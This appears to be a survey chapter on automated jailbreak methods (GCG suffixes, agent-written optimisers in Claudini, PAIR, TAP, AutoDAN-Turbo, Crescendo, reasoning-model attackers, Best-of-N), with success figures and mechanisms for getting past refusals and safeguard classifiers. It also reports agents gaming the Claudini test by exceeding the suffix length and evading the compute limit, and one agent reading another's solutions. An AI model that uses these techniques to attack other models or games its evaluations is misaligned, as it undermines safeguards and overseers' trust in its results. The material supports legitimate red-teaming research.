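In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each of four small or older models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made on a Llama 3.2 model, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to a Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did to Llama. On every model, similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in how well a suffix made for one worked on the other. How a suffix changed the model's activations was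 a much better predictor of success.

The best test on recent commercial models is a study of prompt injection, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). Hofer and colleagues used GCG to make an AI agent carry out instructions hidden in its data, such as sending an email the user never asked for. They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, then tried the successful ones on seven other models. Three larger Qwen models followed the injected instructions in about 22% to 36% of attempts. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in fewer than 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 7.7% when the strings had been optimised over many tasks.

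Making an agent take an action is a different task from getting past a refusal, so these rates don't carry over directly to jailbreaks. Still, they fit what Meade and colleagues found two years earlier. A suffix made on an open model has a fair chance of working on close relatives of that model and a poor chance of working on other models.

### A low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak

The search is difficult partly because GCG minimises the loss on a target phrase, while the attacker wants an answer. Zou and colleagues saw this mismatch in their own transfer experiments. In the first half of a run, the loss fell and the suffix worked increasingly well on other models, but in the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer began to get worse. They took this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to quirks of the source models.

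*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern between requests. Suffixes that ended their search with a loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failures, succeeded on other requests 71.3% of the time. The most successful suffix, at 93.1%, had a loss of 2.04. The test included only 15 suffixes from five source models, so the models or the original requests may explain the difference better than the loss does. But another result also suggests that long searches aren't always necessary. On a Mistral model, suffixes from just 10 steps of GCG transferred to new requests 30% of the time.

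One remedy is to change the objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed phrase with a judge's verdict on replies the model might actually produce. For the toy model, any reply that named Paris would count, whether or not it began with "Sure". This objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) also attributes poor transfer to the restrictive objective. It argues that gradient search explores only part of the space of working prompts and misses many that work across models.

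### Other ways to search

Most methods derived from GCG keep the target phrase and are designed to reach a low loss with less computation. Some improve the choice of token swaps. As Hong and colleagues describe it, Faster-GCG records the suffixes it has visited and penalises replacement tokens whose embeddings are far from the current one, where the gradient's linear estimate is least reliable. I-GCG changes several tokens in one step and starts from a better suffix. AttnGCG adds the model's attention weights to its objective. MAC averages gradients over successive steps to reduce the influence of any misleading one.

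GCG can also get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves. Tan and colleagues tried to avoid this by sometimes accepting a slightly worse suffix, a technique called simulated annealing. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when scored by the refusal-phrase rule, but made no clear difference when scored by the GPT-4o judge.

A second group of methods uses a continuous relaxation, which lets each suffix position hold a blend of tokens during the search, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "hat". No text corresponds to that blend, but the model can process it, so ordinary gradient descent works. The program must then round each blend to the nearest real token, and a blend with a very low loss may become useless when rounded. Two early methods of this kind, PEZ and GBDA, never produced an exact target string in experiments by Zou and colleagues.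 ADC, from 2024, runs several searches in parallel and gradually narrows each blend toward a single token as the model gets more of the target right, so little rounding remains at the end.

A search can also work without gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a random search that begins each difficult request with a suffix that worked on an easier one. Most requests then needed fewer than 200 attempts on Llama 3 8B. Fewer than a tenth needed 4,000, which took about 21 minutes on one A100. RAILS, the method in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), also searches at random. It needs the model's output scores for each token but not its weights, so it can attack a closed model whose interface returns those scores.

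It is unclear how much the gradient contributes. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same, the success rate on two groups of tasks was about 33%, compared with 25% with gradients. Most of the success there seems to have come from testing the candidates. But in *Claudini*, where each method had to force the model to produce random tokens, gradient-free methods did far worse than GCG. The targets may explain the difference, since a model already has some tendency to begin with an agreeable sentence but almost none to output ten unrelated tokens.

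*AmpleGCG* (2024) instead uses finished searches to train a model that generates suffixes, which avoids running a new search for every request.

### Claudini: letting agents write the search

By 2026 there were dozens of such methods, many of them combining pieces of earlier ones. In *Claudini*, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues used coding agents, language models that write and run programs, to develop new ones. The agents received code for 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 and a script for testing new ones. In each round, an agent read its notes and earlier results, wrote a new optimiser, ran the test and recorded what to try next. Every attack had a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, so a method couldn't do better just by running longer.

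In the main experiment, the agents' task was to find an input that made a model output a sequence of random tokens, not to get past a refusal. A search method can't succeed at this by exploiting something peculiar to safety training, such as the importance of the word "Sure", so one that does well is probably good at optimisation in general. For the same reason, the researchers removed the jailbreak-specific parts of older methods, including judges and hand-written templates. This puts some of those methods at a disadvantage. The GCG version of the REINFORCE attack, whose strength is its use of a judge, ranked near the bottom.

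An agent might beat the older methods merely by choosing better settings for them. To check, the researchers tuned 25 of those methods with Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings, using 100 trials for each method. Tuning alone helped considerably. On Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, it reduced GCG's loss on new targets from 7.62 to 5.32.

The agents generally did better still. On the targets used during development, the best tuned older method reached a loss of 1.70, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12, Kimi K2.6 0.28 and GPT-5.5 1.06. GLM-5.1 did worse than the older method, at 1.89. These losses are averages per target token, so a loss of 1.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.18 for each token, and a loss of 0.12 to about 0.89.

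The next table shows losses on new targets for three methods across five models. The tuned method is I-GCG, which had the best average of any older method. (*Claudini* uses that name for a different method from the one that Hong and colleagues describe.)

| Model | GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Claude's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
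| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Claude developed this method on Qwen-2.5-7B, where its lead is greatest. The method also did well on Llama-3-8B, which wasn't used in development. On Llama-2-7B it did worse than plain GCG, and tuned GCG had the lowest loss, at 3.05. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC reached a loss of 0.27 without tuning. The agent's method is the best general choice in this comparison, but an older method might work better against a particular model.

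### Results on safeguards and hardened models

Random tokens are harmless, so the researchers also tested whether the new methods help with real attacks. In separate runs, agents developed methods against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks content against a written policy. The goal was to get requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the safeguard. The best method written by an agent succeeded on 80% of the requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

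The other test applied the methods from the random-token experiment, without further development, to Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The researchers took 50 ordinary tasks and added to the untrusted part of each input an instruction to print a fixed word, followed by a 20-token suffix. The best methods from Claude and Kimi made the model print the word every time, while the best of the tuned older methods succeeded 82% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, Kimi's method reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

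An earlier abstract of *Claudini*, whose figures are still in circulation, gave 40% on the safeguard, against at most 10% for older methods, and 100% on the hardened model, against 56%. In the November 2026 revision, the lead on the hardened model falls from 44 percentage points to 18 because the best older method now scores higher.

The Meta-SecAlign result is the more surprising of the two because nobody adapted the methods to prompt injection, and Claude developed its method on a different model family. A better general optimiser was enough to defeat training meant to stop prompt injection.

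### What the agents contributed

The agents mostly combined existing methods, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm among the results. Claude's best method for random tokens joins ADC with LSGM. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a gradient can travel back either through the layer or around it, and LSGM weakens the part of the gradient that goes through the layer. Kimi separately arrived at the same combination with different settings. Most of the 124 versions in Claude's run changed only the settings of an earlier version.

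The newest ideas were ways to escape when a search gets stuck. One of Claude's versions tracks how long each search has gone without improving and, when it stalls, replaces some of its tokens at random. A later version first returns to the best suffix found so far, so that the random changes aren't made to a poor one. Claude's strongest method against the safeguard picks the seven best single-token swaps at each step. It tests the best one alone, then the best two together, and so on up to all seven, and keeps the combination with the lowest loss. This adapts a published method for changing several tokens at once, but lets the number of changes vary from step to step.

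An ablation, which removes one ingredient to see how much it mattered, supports the researchers' interpretation. The best loss was 0.12 when the agents had the full library of methods, but 2.12 when they started with GCG alone. That is worse than the 1.70 Optuna achieved by tuning a published method. The agents could improve GCG substantially on their own, but they didn't rediscover what people had worked out over several years.

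Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The smallest experiment their agents could run was a complete attack, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, look at what went wrong and try a partial idea. They suggest that a system that allowed this might produce more original methods, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Gaming the test

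Some of the improvements were not real. In the first run against the safeguard, Claude ran out of legitimate ideas after about 95 versions and began to exploit the test. It made the suffix longer than allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. It also started each run from the previous run's finished suffix, which evaded the compute limit. The loss during development fell from about 1.19 to 0.028, but these versions weren't effective on new targets.

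GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts at the random-token task. The input was longer than the target, so the program could start with the target already in the input. This reduced the loss to 0.09, lower than Claude's best. The researchers considered the shortcut valid but unhelpful, told the agent to stop using it and left it out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned older method.

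In another run, the Codex agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked at the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Without separate targets for the final evaluation and people reading what the agents wrote, the study would have reported much larger gains than it achieved.

### What the need for white-box access limits

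The optimisers in *Claudini* need gradients from the target model. Its methods "transfer" to Meta-SecAlign in the sense that the search program works on a new model, given full access to that model's weights, not that a suffix found on one model works on another. An attacker can't run the search on a closed commercial model, and experiments by Hofer and colleagues suggest that a suffix taken from an open model would probably fail. Panfilov and colleagues therefore see limited potential for serious misuse.

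The searches against Meta-SecAlign also differed from an attack through a chat window because they worked directly with token numbers. When a program converts those numbers to text and the model's software splits the text into tokens again, the sequence may change. Hofer and colleagues avoided this by discarding every candidate whose tokens changed in this process, which also leaves the search with fewer swaps to choose from.

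The need for white-box access is less of an obstacle when the target is a safeguard. If a company screens requests to its closed model with a publicly available classifier, an attacker can download the same classifier and search for suffixes that get past it. The main model would still have to understand the request with the suffix attached and not refuse it.

Developers always have white-box access to their own models, so they can run this kind of search, which *Claudini* recommends as a minimum test for any new defence. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, used GPT-5.6-Sol to run the same loop against its own system. *AutoRISE* (2026) also has an agent rewrite an attack program, but scores it with judges that read the target's replies, so it needs no gradients.

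## How do language models write jailbreaks for other models?

Gradient search needs the target model's weights. An attacker who can only send messages and read replies can instead have a second language model write the jailbreaks. This attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model reads the result and tries again. Unlike most suffixes found by gradient search, these prompts are ordinary prose.

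### One round of PAIR

The standard form of this loop is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The user first gives the attacker model a system prompt that states the goal, suggests an approach and includes a few examples. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of this prompt, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority.

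Suppose the target is the toy model that refuses to name capital cities, and the goal is a reply that names the capital of France. One round has four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a prompt, perhaps one that casts the target as a tour guide.
2. The program sends the prompt to the target, which might describe some French museums without naming the city they are in.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns 0, because the capital is missing.
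4. The program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model writes a short assessment of the attempt, for instance that the target took the role but left out the name, and then writes a revised prompt.

The attacker model's context contains the whole history, but the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. Neither model's weights change, so any improvement comes from the attacker's context.

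Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, which limits the search to 90 queries per request. They chose many short conversations because the first or second query was the most likely to succeed. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from starting many conversations than from revising prompts within them. Removing the written assessments lowered its success rate on Vicuna only from 93% to 87%, while removing the examples lowered it to 76%.

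In a test of 100 prohibited requests, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88%, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%. A successful jailbreak took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4, compared with about 256,000 model runs per request for GCG. The average search on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents. PAIR rarely worked on models with heavier safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests for Llama 2, 3% for Claude 1 and none for Claude 2.

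PAIR's prompts also transferred better than GCG's to most other models. For example, 27% of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' readable content, which may exploit weaknesses that models share because they were trained on similar data.

### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). PAIR revises one prompt at a time within each conversation, while TAP has the attacker model write four different revisions of each prompt that survives pruning, so the search forms a tree.

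Most of those branches are useless, and TAP removes them at two points. Before TAP sends prompts to the target, an evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the original information. If a revision for the toy model asked about French cheese instead, TAP would drop it without querying the target. After the target answers the remaining prompts, the evaluator scores the replies, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. TAP runs for up to ten rounds.

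Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, using the same attacker model (Vicuna-13B) and evaluator (GPT-4). The table shows the share of requests that succeeded and the average number of queries sent to the target. The results are for models from 2023 and early 2024.

| Target model | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
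| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

On the GPT models, TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus it succeeded more often but needed twice as many, so part of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

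Tests on GPT-4 Turbo measured the effect of each addition separately. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times for each request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without the check for off-topic prompts, TAP discarded nothing before querying. The success rate fell to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Success can fall without the check because off-topic prompts can fill the ten places that TAP keeps for the next round and push out relevant ones.

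### Where the strategies come from

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker model to work out its approach from a few examples, but it can also be given a list of techniques. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of persuasion techniques from social science research and used it to rewrite requests automatically. For the toy model, a rewrite might cite an invented geography professor or appeal to sympathy for a lost traveller. The paper reports success rates above 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

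Later tests of persuasive rewriting found much lower success rates than the original study's 92%. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called PAP-top5, which succeeded on 5.6% of requests for Llama 2 7B and averaged 11.1% over eight models. The requests, judge and GPT-4 version differed from those in the original study, and the implementation may have differed too. Even so, the gap is too large to treat 92% as a general estimate of how well persuasion works.

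Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own list of strategies, where a strategy is any change to the text that raises a prompt's score. It starts with a loop like PAIR's, in which the attacker model tries whatever it can on 50 practice requests. The program then takes pairs of attempts where one scored higher than the other. A summarizer model describes what the better prompt did differently, names and defines it, and stores it in a library.

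The program stores each strategy with an embedding of the unsuccessful reply that came before the strategy raised the score. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists. To choose the next strategy, the program finds the stored replies most like the target's new reply and selects the strategies that raised the score most after them. If the toy model changed the subject to museums, for example, the program would look for strategies that had worked after other evasive replies. If the selected strategies had raised scores only slightly, the program prompts the attacker model to avoid them and try something new.

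With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 56.4% over the eight targets. Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight predefined strategies, came second with 33.1%, followed by TAP with 26.0% and PAIR with 22.8%. The library's 21 strategies learned by attacking Llama 2 7B also worked against Gemini Pro. They succeeded on 48% of requests when the attacker model was Llama 2 7B and on 64% when it was Llama 3 70B.

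AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over TAP may depend on the set-up. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites a direct comparison by another group that found TAP more effective.

### Training the attacker model

Reinforcement learning stores experience in the attacker model's weights instead of in a library. The attacker model writes prompts, the judge scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards so that the model writes more of the kinds of prompt that scored well. Training needs many queries, but the trained model can write a prompt for a new request immediately.

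*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes "investigator agents" trained in this way. Some have only 1 billion parameters but can jailbreak much larger models. Their strategies are readable and include repetition and placing a summary before the request. *TRAP* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a tree search.

Panfilov and colleagues note that attacker models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer targets. Training can also narrow the range of prompts an attacker writes. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that after training, most of their model's questions contained the same word.

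### Attacks over several turns

All the attacks above can put the whole request in one message. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, instead escalates over a conversation. Each message builds on the target's last reply, so the target gradually supplies the content that the user would otherwise have had to ask for.

Russinovich and colleagues tested how much those replies mattered by asking Llama 2 70B to use a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal. After two preparatory questions, the probability was 99.9% if the last message referred back to the word in the model's earlier text, and below 1% if the message named the word directly. This was one short example, but it suggests why a filter that reads only the user's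 messages would struggle to detect the attack.

Crescendomation, the automated version of the Crescendo attack, used GPT-4 as the attacker model and allowed ten rounds per conversation. One judge measures progress after every reply, and another checks for refusals. When the target refuses, the program deletes the last question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker model's, so the attacker model can rephrase the question while the target has no record of the refusal. An attacker can do the same on any service that lets users edit earlier messages or resend the conversation with every call, as most programming interfaces do.

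Russinovich and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of 50 requests to GPT-4. Crescendomation succeeded in 56.2% of runs, compared with 40.0% for PAIR. Crescendomation succeeded at least once in ten runs for 98% of the requests, and PAIR did so for 76%.

Automated multi-turn attacks have also defeated circuit breakers, a defence that worked well against single messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used an open-source version of Crescendo against a model retrained with circuit breakers. The scoring model counted 54.2% of the attempts as successful, while an earlier study had found an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The two studies used different requests and judges, but such a large gap probably reflects a real weakness to multi-turn attacks.

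### Reasoning models as attackers

Crescendomation gives its attacker model a fixed plan and several supporting judges. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) removed most of this support. Its attackers were reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the target could not see this reasoning. Each attacker received one system prompt with the goal and some advice, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further help.

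The four attacker models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacked nine target models with 70 harmful requests from seven categories. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own scores on 100 replies.

The table shows how many of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply from seven of the targets.

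| Target model | Requests with a top-scoring reply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.00% |

As a first control, the researchers sent the requests directly to the target models, without the conversations. The average harm score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3's replies received the top harm score for only about 4% of requests, which shows that the conversations made a difference.

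A second control used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker with the same system prompt. Only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential, but they tested only one attacker without it. Reasoning was also not sufficient, since replies to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged 0.55, lower than the 0.885 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

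The attacks were also not fully autonomous, because although the attacker models worked without supervision, the researchers had supplied much of the plan by suggesting persuasive strategies in the system prompt. The models mostly kept to these strategies. When the researchers cut the prompt to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacks no longer appeared to work.

In a small test, the researchers defended the target fairly well by adding a fixed instruction to every message it received. The instruction told the target to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards harm. Only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then drew a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure how often the instruction would make a model refuse harmless conversations.

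### What the 97% figure measures

The number most often quoted from this study is 97.14%, given in its abstract as the success rate "across all model combinations". *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* repeats it as an overall success rate. Failure-First, a website about AI safety testing, cites it to argue that even well-aligned models are vulnerable to multi-turn attacks by reasoning models.

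In the paper's results section, the "overall success rate" of 97.14% is the share of requests, 68 out of 70, for which at least one of 360 replies received the top score. It is not an average across conversations. The 360 replies come from pairing each of four attacker models with each of nine targets, which makes 36 conversations per request, with ten replies in each.

The figure can't be an average over the pairs of models, because it is higher than the 90% for DeepSeek-R1, the best single attacker. For that 90%, a request counted as successful if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply. Individual replies rarely reached the top score. The rate was highest for cybercrime, at 7.89% of replies.

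The 97% is therefore an estimate of the chance that someone with access to all these models could get a harmful answer from at least one of them. That may be the right measure for a person who only wants the answer, but it doesn't show how well a particular model resists attack.

### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining other models' safety training, but they tested only four attacker models, which is too few to establish a trend. Panfilov and colleagues tested the idea on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using PAIR, TAP, persuasive rewriting and Crescendo on 50 requests.

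Many models refuse to help write jailbreaks, which would hide how well they can do it. The researchers therefore first trained 22 open models not to refuse, using about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. An attacker model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84).

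More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, so the researchers modelled success as a function of the gap between the two models. If a and t are the test scores of the attacker and target, as fractions, the gap is:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that moving from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than moving from 0.50 to 0.55. For the typical target, the fitted relationship was:

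logit(ASR) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

When the attacker and target have equal scores, δ is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. An attacker with a score of 0.62 against a target with 0.80 would succeed on about 9% of requests. If they swapped roles, the predicted ASR would be 68%.

A curve fitted on Qwen2.5 targets also matched the results for newer closed models from Google and OpenAI. But three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B were much harder to jailbreak than their test scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the typical curve. They suggest that heavier safety training explains the difference. Resistance didn't closely follow capability in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests either, since Llama 3.1 70B resisted better than several newer models.

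Safety training may make a capable model a poor attacker, which is compatible with the trend among attackers that don't refuse. In tests of PAIR against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 69% as the attacker, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself, which has far fewer parameters, and 88% for Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training and trouble producing the required format held GPT-3.5 back. Russinovich and colleagues warn that safety training can make an attacker model refuse to write Crescendo prompts. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation, citing ethical concerns, once it recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded.

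AutoDAN-Turbo is a better counterexample, because replacing its 7-billion-parameter Gemma attacker with Llama 3 70B raised the average success rate only from 56.4% to 57.7%. Its library of tested strategies and its limit of up to 150 attempts per request may make up for a weaker attacker model. The small trained investigators also show that special training can partly replace general ability. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework may not capture such cases.

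The attacker model's capability helps explain one disagreement between studies. Russinovich and colleagues found Crescendo better than PAIR, while Panfilov and colleagues found it worse overall with an equal number of queries, although it did better on the more resistant targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4, which was much more capable than the open attacker models in their own tests.

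The evidence supports the claim that a more capable model usually makes a better attacker with the same method, provided that the models don't refuse and have no special training. It gives weaker support to the forecast by Panfilov and colleagues that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They represented a human as a language model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, but a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how a person learns from one jailbreak and adapts it to the next. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the test's social-science questions than on its science and mathematics questions, which might reflect skill at persuasion.

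### Repetition and the judge

Attacker models tend to reuse the same few strategies. Role play produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks that PAIR obtained on Vicuna. In the conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues analysed, about 85% of the attacker models' messages used flattery or tried to build rapport, and about two-thirds set the request in an educational or hypothetical context. A developer who tests only with such attackers may learn little about weaknesses that can only be exploited in other ways, such as with ciphers.

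The judge inside the loop can also mislead the search. A false success stops the search with a prompt that doesn't work, while a missed success wastes queries or discards a good prompt. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as PAIR's judge because it wrongly passed only 7% of failed attempts in their test, although it missed 47% of real successes. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, sometimes acknowledged that a reply completed the task but marked it as a failure because the content broke safety rules, so they added a second judge to check the first one's explanations.

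However, a better judge may not lead to better prompts. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and changed only the judge. At least one of 25 prompts worked for nearly the same share of requests, whichever judge they used. A more capable judge was only better at picking out the prompt that worked. A tester can therefore run PAIR with a cheap judge, save all the replies and have a more accurate judge grade them afterwards.

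That shortcut is riskier for methods that learn from the scores. AutoDAN-Turbo would store a strategy that scored well without jailbreaking the target, and reinforcement learning would train the attacker model to produce more prompts with the same flaw.

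## How do random variation and combined text transformations find jailbreaks?

An attacker who sees only a model's replies can search for jailbreaks by changing a prompt, sending it and keeping the changes that help. This search needs no gradients, and the changes can be as simple as scrambling letters. These methods differ mainly in how much they use the result of each attempt to guide the next.

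### Mutation and selection

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them and builds the next population from the best ones. It makes new candidates by mutation, which changes one candidate, and by crossover, which combines parts of two. For the toy model that refuses to name capital cities, the population might be twenty stories about tour guides, each with a gap for the question. Mutation might shorten a story, and crossover might join the opening of one to the ending of another. The program puts the same few questions into every story and keeps the stories that get the most answers. The survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024) describes evolutionary methods as a way to attack models when the attacker has only black-box access.

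*GPTFUZZER* (2023) mutates complete jailbreak templates, starting with ones that people wrote. Its name comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs until one makes it fail. The program has to divide its attempts between templates that have already done well (exploitation) and templates it has rarely tried (exploration). Some templates that had failed against the target succeeded after mutation, so old jailbreaks can still be useful starting points. GPTFuzzer leaves the request itself unchanged, so a keyword filter can still block the prompt.

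AutoDAN, also from 2023, is a separate method from AutoDAN-Turbo. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hierarchical genetic algorithm. It works on two levels, recombining the sentences of a prompt and varying the words within each sentence. It scores candidates by the token-forcing loss, so it needs a model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

Both methods have done badly against newer models. In *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), AutoDAN had an average success rate of 20.8% across seven models from 2024 and 2025, and it never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), with up to ten queries per request, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 78.3% of requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers may have trained the newer model on similar templates.

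A genetic search can also fill its population with near-copies of one successful attack. To avoid this, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks into a grid by strategy and encoding, so that each attack competes only with others in the same cell.

### Repeated random perturbation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that alters a request at random, sends it, and has a model judge the reply. If the attempt fails, the program alters the original request in a different way, for up to N attempts. It keeps no population of prompts and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. It alters text by scrambling letters, capitalizing at random and making small changes to individual characters. For the toy model, one attempt might read "WhAt is tHe cpaital of Frnace?"

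With 10,000 attempts per request, this method succeeded on 89% of 159 requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When sent each request once, unaltered, Claude answered only 0.6% of them and Gemini answered none. The researchers read every reply that the judge had flagged, which matters because so many attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Most successes took far fewer than 10,000 attempts. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts were enough for 50% of requests, at a total cost of $9.

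The same approach works on images and speech. Hughes and colleagues drew the request as text in varying fonts, sizes and colours, or changed the speed, pitch and background noise of a recording of it. With 7,200 attempts, the images jailbroke GPT-4o on 56% of requests, and the recordings jailbroke its voice version on 71%.

Best-of-N succeeds partly because the model's replies vary randomly, since resending an unchanged request also works occasionally. But Hughes and colleagues found that, across 500 attempts, altering the text raised the ASR on three leading models to between 3.5 and 22 times that of resending the same request. Best-of-N also worked at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Removing the randomness in this way lowered the ASR by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

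The successful alterations had nothing obvious in common. Text prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time when the researchers resubmitted them. Best-of-N therefore finds individual prompts that happen to work, and an attacker has to repeat the search for each new request.

An attacker can shorten the search by combining it with another jailbreak. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a many-shot prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. Random alterations needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach an ASR of 74% without the prefix, and 274 with it.

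### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR rose predictably with the number of attempts. They fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

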